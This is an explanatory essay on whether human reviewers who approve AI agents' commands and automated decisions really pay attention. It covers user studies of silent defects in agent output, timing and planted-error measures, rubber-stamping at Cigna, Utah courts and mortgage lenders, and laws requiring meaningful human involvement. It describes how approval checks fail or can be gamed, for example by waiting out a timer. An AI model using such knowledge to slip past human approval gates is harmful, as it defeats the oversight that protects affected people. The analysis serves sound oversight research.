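Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Part of this difference may be because those who found a defect then had to fix it and test the fix. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they caught the defect, at 62% compared with 43%. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that they were reading or thinking during the pauses. This measure is of no use at a permission prompt, where there is usually nothing to type.

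Participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. In the pooled results, people moved their eyes less often on tasks where they caught the defect. But the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other showed the opposite pattern in how often their eyes came to rest. None of the heart or breathing measures reliably separated caught defects from missed ones. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that universal thresholds may be unsuitable because people differed so much.

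Self-reports did help when the researchers compared each person's ratings across tasks. The same 16 participants rated the thoroughness of their checking almost one point higher on a five-point scale for the task where they caught the defect. This difference might not hold in a workplace where people could get into trouble for rating their own checking low.

In 65 of the study's 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the required checks, such as testing the program on an example or asking the agent to check its own work. But their tests produced evidence of the defect in only 35 tasks, and in five of those they failed to recognise it. A manager who counted extra checks in the activity records would have thought that over 90% of the reviews were diligent.

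Skill and difficulty also affected the results. Beginners caught 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. The catch rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. A reviewer's score on planted errors will likewise depend on which errors the deployer plants, so comparisons are fair only between reviewers who have seen similar errors.

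Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds up, a planted error followed by feedback may make a reviewer more alert only briefly, and a deployer who plants several close together will overestimate how alert that reviewer normally is.

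### Three reviewers who are hard to classify

A database expert may recognise a safe command in one second, while another reviewer may make coffee for four minutes and then approve the prompt unread. A third may be unable to approve anything for the first five seconds because their employer has disabled the "yes" key.

| Measure | Fast expert | Slow but absent reviewer | Reviewer who waits out the timer |
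|---|---|---|---|
| Decision time shorter than reading time | Wrongly flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Decision time that doesn't rise with risk | Not flagged, if the expert slows down for dangerous commands | Flagged, but only over many prompts | Flagged |
| Long run of approvals | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Weak evidence |
| Details never opened | Possibly wrongly flagged | Flagged, if there are details to open | Flagged, if there are details to open |
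| Missed planted errors | Passes | Fails | Fails |

The mixture model does badly on all three. It assigns a very high probability of inattention to the expert and a very low one to the coffee drinker. With the timer, a reviewer who used to approve after 1.5 seconds approves after five, and the probability of inattention drops from 99.9% to 22%, although the reviewer is paying no more attention than before. If the deployer sets the timer to 12 seconds, the model will assign almost everyone a low probability of inattention.

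A deployer who introduces a timer should therefore measure decision time from the moment the key starts working, and look for approvals that cluster just after it. But a reviewer who knows about this check can wait a few seconds longer. A test with planted errors is much harder to cheat, because the easiest way to pass it is to read the prompts. As with any catch rate, the deployer also has to count refusals of safe commands.

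### The cost of monitoring reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues call all of these measures a form of workplace surveillance, and warn that an employer could reuse the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluations. They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If decision times affect reviewers' pay, reviewers have a good reason to wait before approving an action, even if they don't spend that time examining it.

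Recording the time of each approval is a small addition to the records many deployers could already collect. Eye tracking and heart monitoring are far more intrusive, and since they didn't work reliably even in a laboratory, deployers have little reason to use them.

Planting errors is not very intrusive, but it involves some deception. Hutchison and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board to plant errors without warning the students. An employer can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that some prompts are tests, without saying which. But some reviewers may then approve a prompt they suspect is a test, thinking nothing is at stake, as Anthropic's testers may have done.

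A time threshold can also lead to false accusations of inattention. In the mixture example, a threshold of 4.2 seconds flags about 4% of attentive approvals. A company whose reviewers give 10,000 attentive approvals a day would wrongly flag around 400, many of them probably from its fastest experts.

It seems best to use the results mainly to change working conditions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could get a break, a change of task or more training. If a whole team's decision times drop sharply every afternoon, the deployer probably has too many prompts or too few reviewers, and can learn this without looking at individual records.

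### One session and one approval

Approval logs are much better evidence of a reviewer's attention over a whole session than of their attention to a single approval. Testing researchers make a similar distinction. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* describes measures of rapid guessing for test-takers, questions and individual responses. When researchers only need a reasonably accurate average, misclassifying a few responses does little harm.

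In the mixture model, the developer's session contains about 108 inattentive approvals and 72 attentive ones. A threshold of 4.2 seconds misses about two of the inattentive approvals and wrongly flags about three of the attentive ones. The resulting count of 109 is very close to the model's total, even though the threshold misclassifies about five approvals. The deletion could be one of those five, so an accurate total doesn't establish whether the developer was paying attention when approving it. The timing records of insurers and judges have the same limitation, because an average over many decisions doesn't show how someone made a particular one.

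A reviewer's record on planted errors, like the drop in catch rate late in a session, only indicates how suspicious to be before looking at the approval itself. A developer who missed eight of ten planted errors may still have read the deletion prompt, and one who caught nine of ten may have been distracted when it appeared.

The outcome of an action can give some evidence about whether the reviewer was paying attention. Suppose a reviewer approved a command after five seconds, which gives a 22% chance of inattention in the model, and the command later proved harmful. If attentive reviewers catch 80% of such commands and inattentive ones catch none, the chance of inattention rises to about 59%, because an attentive reviewer would probably have refused. This reasoning only works if the prompt contained enough information to reveal the harm, and an investigator who knows the outcome can easily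 overestimate how obvious the danger was.

In the developer's case, the investigator would do better to look at what happened before the prompt appeared, such as whether the developer had just checked that nothing was using the table. More precise timing wouldn't show whether the developer recognised the table's name or pressed the key without looking.

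## Insurers, judges and banks that signed without reading

Insurance doctors, judges and bank employees were signing documents faster than they could have read them long before anyone approved an AI agent's commands. A law or contract required a person to make each decision, but evidence later showed that many of those responsible had done little more than sign. Courts and regulators then had to decide how much the signatures counted.

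### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second denial

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled this step. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it isn't, the system marks the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who signs denials in batches.

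According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials, or 0.2 seconds each. Alan Muney, who led the team that built the claims system, told reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

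An average of 1.2 seconds per denial leaves time for few careful reviews. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a proper review takes one minute, the doctors could have properly reviewed at most 6,000 claims, or 2% of the total, even if they spent no time on the rest. So if the figure is right, we can be confident that the doctors barely looked at most of the claims, though we can't be confident that they ignored any particular one.

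Cigna told the reporters that their work was "biased and incomplete", that it had built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that its doctors did examine claims before rejecting them. It didn't respond to detailed questions about the numbers. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate without offering another. It said medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, a list that doesn't mention the patient's medical records.

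Cigna has a reasonable point that some denials need very little reading. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses, a doctor can spot a mismatch by comparing two codes. But a doctor who sees only the codes can't tell whether the policy makes sense for the patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, had a $350 blood test that confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying that van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Such a deficiency is hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

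Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. ProPublica later reported on a congressional letter to Cigna that cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appeals of a different kind of denial, in which an insurer refuses to approve a procedure in advance. The letter only suggested that the rate for PxDx might be similar, and people who appeal probably have stronger cases than people who don't.

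### The lawsuit over PxDx

Policyholders sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023 (Kisting-Leung v. Cigna). Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide, because they were the ones using PxDx.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the reading that the plans let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He applied the same reasoning to a California statute under which only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary. If the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, he wrote, they couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

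The judge hasn't found that this is what happened. At that stage of a lawsuit, a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. Even so, the ruling clearly states that a signature from the right person may not satisfy a rule that a person must decide.

The same order dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for benefits because they hadn't identified any terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. An insurer can therefore use an improper process to deny a claim it was entitled to deny. The surviving claims are about the process. The plaintiffs want the court to order Cigna to stop handling claims this way and to give up money it gained by doing so. The judge confirmed that such an order was available but left the question of money open. He also noted that they hadn't asked for reprocessing, in which an insurer decides a claim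 again by the correct standard. Reprocessing would be the most direct remedy when nobody really considered the claim the first time.

Three of the six plaintiffs also lost their claims about PxDx because they couldn't show that Cigna had used it on them. Cigna produced a sworn statement that it always sends a particular letter after a PxDx denial and had sent none to these three, and the plaintiffs had no evidence against this. A person who wants to challenge a rubber-stamped decision may first need records showing which decisions were rubber-stamped, and the institution usually holds them.

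According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the case by August 2026, and the existing schedule set the trial for November 2027. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people. If the court agrees, it could decide for all of them at once whether the process was lawful, which individual appeals could not do.

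### Search warrants in Utah

A judge who considers a search warrant has much the same job as a reviewer at an approval gate. A police officer proposes an intrusive action and gives the reasons in a sworn statement (an affidavit). The judge must decide whether there is probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime.

Utah's electronic warrant system records when a judge opens each application and when the judge decides. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) uses these records to study 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, which more than 3,200 officers submitted to nearly 120 judges and magistrates. The judges approved over 93% on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and one in ten took a minute or less.

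At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a person can read about 720 words in three minutes. De Figueiredo and colleagues compared review times with the length and complexity of the affidavits and concluded that judges had skimmed or not fully read at least half of the warrants they approved. Electronic forms probably aren't the cause, since the article cites a 1985 study in which observers timed 84 warrant proceedings and recorded a median of two minutes and 12 seconds.

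Some of these times have innocent explanations. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that one judge spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before approving the search of a massage parlour. Court officials told the newspaper that a judge who has already rejected an application only needs to check the corrections, and that officers working on a large investigation may repeat the same facts in several affidavits. de Figueiredo and colleagues tested for both, and for standard wording and simple drink-driving warrants, and their conclusion held. The Utah Judiciary said in a statement to KSL NewsRadio that the study contained inaccuracies and had problems with its methods.

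As de Figueiredo and colleagues say, their study doesn't support the view that Utah's judges approve all warrants without reading them. Some warrants went through several revisions before approval, and judges sent back or refused nearly 7% of applications the first time. Approval rates sometimes differed by 15 or 20 percentage points between judges in the same district, which wouldn't happen if they all approved applications automatically. Probable cause is also a low standard, so a short review may often be enough. The data come from a single state and leave out a small percentage of warrants that courts had sealed.

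Review times are also less informative than the contents of the warrants that judges approved. De Figueiredo and colleagues read a random sample of approved warrants and found that some were unconstitutionally vague, some relied on uncorroborated evidence and some contained important errors that the judge had missed. These are failures of review, but a judge who read every word could have made some of the same mistakes.

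In response to the earlier figures, some groups wanted a state law requiring judges to explain in writing why they had approved a warrant (Salt Lake Tribune, 2019). Writing a reason without reading the warrant is harder than clicking to approve it, though a busy judge could paste in the same reason every time. The proposal wouldn't have affected warrants that judges had already signed.

### What courts do about a rubber-stamping judge

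Mistakes in approving warrants are rarely corrected later, according to de Figueiredo and colleagues. *Zealous Officers and Neutral Magistrates*, a law review article, describes magistrates who approve boilerplate applications in minutes and a Supreme Court that defers heavily to their findings.

The usual remedy for an illegal search is to keep the evidence out of court. In United States v. Leon (1984), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors can generally still use the evidence if police officers reasonably relied on a warrant that later turned out to be invalid. The Court reasoned that excluding evidence is meant to deter police misconduct, and that punishing officers for a judge's mistake won't do that.

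The Court did say that a magistrate must not be a mere rubber stamp for the police. It also said that courts should still exclude evidence in several situations, including when the judge "wholly abandoned his judicial role". Its example was Lo-Ji Sales v. New York (1979), in which a town justice signed a warrant to search an adult bookshop while the list of items to be seized was still largely blank. He then accompanied the police and spent nearly six hours deciding on the spot what they should take. The Supreme Court unanimously held the search unlawful and reversed the shop's conviction.

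Lo-Ji Sales is an odd precedent for inattention, since the town justice examined the shop's stock at length. He was at fault because he joined the search and was no longer neutral. A judge who signs without reading does too little rather than too much, and lower courts have had to decide whether the exception covers that.

Courts have reached different results when a judge signed a warrant without reading the documents carefully. In United States v. Breckenridge (1986), the judge hadn't read the affidavit, but a federal appeals court allowed the evidence because the officer had good reason to think that the judge had read it. In United States v. Decker (1992), another appeals court excluded the evidence. The judge hadn't read the warrant closely enough to notice that it didn't list the things the police wanted to seize, a defect that anyone holding the document could see.

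Under this approach, what the police could have known matters more than what the judge did. With electronic warrants, an officer who submits nine pages and receives an approval half a minute later has some reason to doubt that anyone read them. Courts will not necessarily exclude the evidence, because the officer may assume that the judge is fast or already knows the case. But the timestamps make it harder to claim that nobody could have noticed the judge had not read the pages.

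When a court excludes the evidence, it removes the benefit of the search, but the police have already searched the house.

### Robo-signed foreclosures

In about half of US states, a lender has to go to court before taking and selling the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. Many borrowers don't contest the case. The lender can then win without a trial by filing an affidavit in which an employee swears from personal knowledge that the borrower has defaulted and owes a stated amount.

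Lawyers for homeowners began questioning the people who signed these affidavits. Jeffrey Stephan, who led a document team at the loan company GMAC Mortgage, testified in 2009 and 2010 that he signed thousands of documents a month. One estimate was about 10,000, which leaves about a minute for each in a normal working month. In a Maine case, he said that he checked the figures, the borrower's name and his own authority to sign, but didn't otherwise know what the affidavit contained. He also didn't check that the attachments were there, and he didn't sign in front of the notary who certified his signature. Signers at other banks gave similar accounts, and the practice became known as robo-signing.

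The signers admitted under oath what they hadn't read, which is much stronger evidence than a log of decision times. The lenders couldn't plausibly deny it. GMAC's parent company called the problem technical and maintained that the facts in the affidavits were correct. In the autumn of 2010, GMAC and several large banks paused foreclosures or evictions in many states, then replaced affidavits in pending cases and resumed, sometimes within weeks.

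Courts could also act in cases that were still open. In the Maine case, Federal National Mortgage Association v. Bradbury, the trial judge set aside the ruling against the homeowner, found that the lender's side had submitted Stephan's affidavit in bad faith, and ordered it to pay some of her legal costs. In 2011 Maine's highest court called the affidavit "a disturbing example of a reprehensible practice" but refused to impose a further penalty for contempt.

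Homeowners whose foreclosures were already complete mostly received money. In 2012 the federal government and 49 states reached a $25 billion settlement with the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures. Much of the value went to borrowers who still had their homes. People who had lost theirs between 2008 and 2011 could claim a payment of roughly $1,500 each. The settlement didn't return any homes, but it left borrowers free to sue. The servicers also agreed to require anyone who signs an affidavit to first review the records that support it.

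Federal bank regulators tried something more ambitious in 2011, when they ordered large servicers to hire consultants to check foreclosure files from 2009 and 2010 one by one and compensate borrowers who had suffered financial harm. The work was slow and expensive, and in 2013 the regulators ended it early for most of the servicers and had them pay borrowers between $300 and $125,000 instead. The amount depended on the borrower's category, such as whether the foreclosure was complete, and not on what a reviewer had found in the file. Many borrowers therefore received compensation without learning whether the affidavit in their case was wrong.

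Courts did void completed foreclosures for a different kind of defect. In U.S. Bank v. Ibanez (2011), the highest court in Massachusetts held that two foreclosure sales from 2007 were void because the banks couldn't show they had held the mortgages at the time. Reading the affidavits carefully wouldn't have fixed this defect, because the banks had lacked the right to foreclose.

Individuals faced harsher consequences for forgery. Lorraine Brown, who ran the document company DocX, received a five-year prison sentence in 2013 for a scheme in which employees signed mortgage documents in other people's names.

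### How much was undone

It was rare in all three cases for anyone to undo a decision merely because the person who signed it hadn't read it.

| | Cigna | Utah warrants | Robo-signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that people didn't read | Average decision time and former employees' accounts | Timestamps, document lengths and a sample of warrants | Sworn admissions by the signers |
| The institution's reply | The figure is wrong, and the doctors did review the claims | The study contains errors | The defects were technical and the facts correct |
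| Did the decisions stand? | Yes, unless the patient appealed successfully | Usually, and excluding evidence can't reverse a search | Usually, if the foreclosure was complete |
| What else happened | A lawsuit that could change the process | Proposals for written reasons | Payments, new rules and replacement affidavits |

These entries are imprecise because no reliable reversal rate is available for any of the three. The best figure is Cigna's estimate that 5% of patients would appeal, which sets only a rough upper limit on reversals. We also can't assume that institutions with less public attention behave as these did. The banks paid billions after a national scandal, but an organisation whose reviewers rubber-stamp in private may never pay anything.

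Bad approvals were easier to undo when they were caught early. While a foreclosure case was open, the court could set aside its ruling and the lender could replace a bad affidavit with a proper one. After the sale, reversal was harder because someone else might be living in the house. Cigna's denials are easier to reverse because Cigna can still pay a claim years later, but most of them probably stand too, since each patient has to start an appeal over a few hundred dollars. For an AI agent, the equivalent question is whether the approved command has run. An organisation that discovers inattentive approvals can still ask someone to review a standing permission rule or a scheduled change, but it can't restore a deleted table by declaring the approval void.

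The institutions could also defend their decisions as correct even if nobody had read the documents. Most of the homeowners really had stopped paying, so a careful employee would probably have signed the same affidavits. Cigna similarly argues that it was entitled to deny the claims. This defence is strong if careful review would have led to the same decision, but that is hard to establish without doing the review. Even a second review may not settle whether a decision was right. The second Cigna doctor who considered van Terheyden's blood test made the same decision as the first, and only a reviewer from outside the company reversed it.

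## When the law requires human involvement to be meaningful

Newer laws on automated decisions impose extra duties on an organisation when a computer alone makes an important decision about someone. The organisation can't avoid these duties by having an employee click "approve" on whatever the computer proposes. The employee has to take a real part in the decision, a standard known as meaningful human involvement.

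Most of these rules concern decisions about people, such as a refused loan or a dismissal, and rarely cover a coding agent's commands. The developer who approved the deletion of a database table wasn't deciding anything about a particular customer, so the rules probably don't apply, even though customers could be harmed. Suppose instead that an agent assesses job applicants and a recruiter must approve each rejection. The recruiter approves 180 rejections in three hours, including one after 1.5 seconds.

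### The token gesture in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent.

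In joint guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an organisation avoid Article 22 with a single keypress. According to IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR*, the first draft already ruled out avoiding the article by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, quotes the central passage, under which oversight must be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The person responsible should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

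The recruiter may well have authority and competence even without paying attention. But the guidelines also require the reviewer to consider the data, so they cover actual attention too. Their example of fabricated involvement, however, is someone who routinely applies automatic profiles without influencing the result. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes the same emphasis on routine in early British advice. This emphasis fits a recruiter who never looks at applications better than one who usually does but missed this one.

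Under the wording about relevant data, a single unread rejection should probably count as solely automated because nobody considered that applicant's data, though the point isn't settled. In *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the Dutch regulator acknowledged that nobody had yet fully defined what makes human intervention meaningful. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises the regulator's final guidance, under which assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use. A recruiter who read only the agent's score, however carefully, would also fail that test.

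If the rejection was solely automated and no exception applies, the employer has broken the law. Regulators can fine the employer up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the applicant can claim compensation for damage. But the GDPR doesn't make the decision void, and an applicant who wins doesn't automatically get the job or even a new assessment.

### A credit score and some dismissed drivers

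In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered how Article 22 applies when a computer produces an output before a person makes the decision (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision.

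The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that treating the score as only a preparatory step would leave a gap in people's protection. They also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

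This test concerns how much the output influences the result, so it doesn't depend on how long anyone at the lender spent reading. The court didn't examine individual loan officers' work, and the judgment doesn't establish that careful review is useless. But it suggests that a human approval at the end may not help if the outcome was effectively fixed earlier. If the recruiter rejects nearly every applicant the agent scores low, a court could treat the scoring as the decision.

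The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more closely at reviewers in April 2023, in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said that specialised employees had reviewed the cases and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. A lower court had accepted this explanation, but the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act.

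Uber lost because it failed to prove real human involvement, and nobody had to show that a particular employee wasn't paying attention. An organisation that has to prove the same thing will need more than an approval log with an "accept" and a timestamp. The court's main remedy was to order Uber to explain the logic behind the decisions. In the Ola case, the court required Ola to explain how it used drivers' fraud scores and earnings profiles.

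### The British test applies to every decision

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) replaced Article 22, which covers automated decisions. The new rules took effect in February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

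The Act doesn't define the phrase further, so much depends on the regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). According to the draft guidance in ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
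- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person. The ICO adds that occasional spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. On this reasoning, if the recruiter ignored one applicant's data, that rejection was solely automated, even if the recruiter considered the other 179 carefully. The draft is the clearest basis for saying that one inattentive approval can change a decision's legal status.

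The consequences are milder in the UK than under the EU's rule. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the regulator describing the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Employers may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health information, and an unread approval could make such a decision unlawful.

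An employer that assumed all 180 reviews were real probably didn't offer these safeguards to anyone. It can't reliably identify the unread rejections afterwards, because approval logs are poor evidence about single decisions, so it would be sensible to offer the safeguards to all 180 applicants. The ICO gives similar advice to organisations that can't tell which people a decision will affect significantly.

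Two other parts of the same Act set different tests. For the intelligence services, a decision is entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it. An approval gate provides that opportunity even if the reviewer isn't paying attention. Because Parliament wrote a rule there that a keypress could satisfy, it is harder to argue that "meaningful involvement" requires no more than a keypress. The police may skip the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. A careful later review can then partly make up for an inattentive first one.

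British employers seem to overestimate how much their reviewers do. The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for a report on recruitment. According to Inside Privacy, many employers said their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence suggested that people often had no meaningful part in making them. The employers took part voluntarily, so they may not be typical.

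The regulator also describes how to test whether reviews are real. ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, recommends manageable caseloads and a log of every override with the reasons for it. It suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, much like planted errors. It also expects organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again or overturning them, for instance if a reviewer turns out to be "rogue". This is close to a remedy for inattentive approvals, but the toolkit doesn't say how bad a reviewer's record must be before the organisation reopens their cases.

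None of this is final. The consultation on the draft closed in May, and ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published in November, still lists guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the code is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

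### California's three conditions

In September 2025, California's privacy agency completed binding regulations that define human involvement. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. A technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement.

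Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The review requirement depends on what the person does in each case, so our recruiter could meet the other two every time but fail this one in the case that took 1.5 seconds. Since the definition refers to making "a decision", one lapse could be enough to fall short of it, though a regulator would probably be more interested in a pattern.

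A covered business that uses such technology for significant decisions must tell people beforehand, explain how it works if they ask and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. Businesses that already use the technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. If an employer relied on the recruiter to keep its system outside these rules, but the recruiter wasn't reading, the employer can no longer give the applicant the required notice before the decision.

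In September 2026, California also adopted a law against firing decisions made by AI alone. The word "alone" raises the same difficulty as "solely" in the GDPR, because a manager who approves a dismissal without reading it has technically taken part in the decision. An employer would be unwise to rely on such an approval, and would be much safer relying on a manager who meets the three conditions in the privacy regulations.

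### The EU AI Act regulates the conditions for review

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes duties on the makers and deployers of high-risk AI systems, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Those duties apply whether or not a person makes the final decision, and regardless of how carefully that person reviews the system's output. An employer therefore can't escape them by adding a reviewer.

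Under Article 14, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this task must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

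Article 14 requires makers to enable oversight, but not to ensure that it happens. A screen could warn the recruiter about automation bias before every decision and display a large "override" button, and the recruiter could still approve everything without reading it. The maker wouldn't necessarily have broken the article.

Article 26 covers the deployer, here the employer. It must follow the system's instructions for use, monitor how the system operates, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. One lapse by the recruiter probably doesn't breach this article, but thousands of approvals at two seconds each could be good evidence that the employer hadn't provided enough support. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever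 is higher for a large company. Like the GDPR, the Act doesn't void the resulting decisions.

Remote biometric identification is the one exception to this focus on general conditions. If a system such as a face-recognition camera reports a match, the deployer may not act on it until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum, where such systems are particularly likely to be used.

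A second reviewer helps less than one might expect if both are inattentive. If two people each caught wrong matches at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's testers, and their lapses were independent, together they would catch about 25%. They would catch fewer if the second person trusted the first. The Act requires separate verification, but according to one of its recitals (the explanatory notes that precede the articles), it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. Such a log would show that two people had confirmed the match, but not that either had paid attention.

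These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholars Schwemer and Koivisto criticise the Act for presuming that overseers have almost superhuman capacities. They have a point about how much is expected of one person, who must monitor, interpret and intervene. But Article 26 at least makes the deployer responsible for choosing and supporting that person, and many lapses of attention begin with poor selection or support.

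### One inattentive approval under each law

In the table, "powers" means what the reviewer is able and allowed to do, "design" means how the organisation or the system's maker arranged the review, and "attention" means what the reviewer considered. The answers in the third column are interpretations of the rules and guidance, because none of these texts mentions an isolated lapse in attention.

| Law | What the test looks at | Can one inattentive approval make a decision solely automated? | What follows? |
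|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Powers and attention, plus the influence of the output after SCHUFA | Probably, though the guidelines stress routine behaviour | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies |
| UK rules, with the ICO's draft | Powers, training and attention | Yes, on the draft's wording | The person is entitled to safeguards, with stricter limits for sensitive data |
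| UK rules for intelligence services | The opportunity to intervene | No | Nothing |
| California's privacy regulations | Knowledge, authority and attention | Arguably | Duties to notify, explain and usually offer an opt-out |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Mainly design | The question doesn't arise | Possible fines if the maker or deployer broke its own duties |

The employer in our example could therefore comply with Article 26 of the AI Act by choosing and supporting a good recruiter, and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR because the recruiter left one application unread.

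### What these tests assume about reviewers

Even where a law requires reviewers to pay attention, organisations usually show compliance through things that are easier to document, such as job descriptions and training. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, examined the assumptions behind such arrangements in a September 2025 paper. The paper isn't a legal interpretation, but it gives examples in which the formal conditions were met and the oversight still failed.

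People with formal authority to override an algorithm often lack that authority in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A test based only on the advisers' formal powers would have missed these constraints.

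Training in the system's logic may not be enough either. In one experiment the EDPS describes, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases, some with help from a machine-learning system. When the system gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation, their choices were significantly less accurate. An explanation can make a reviewer more willing to accept a mistake, which complicates rules that treat understanding the output as part of meaningful involvement.

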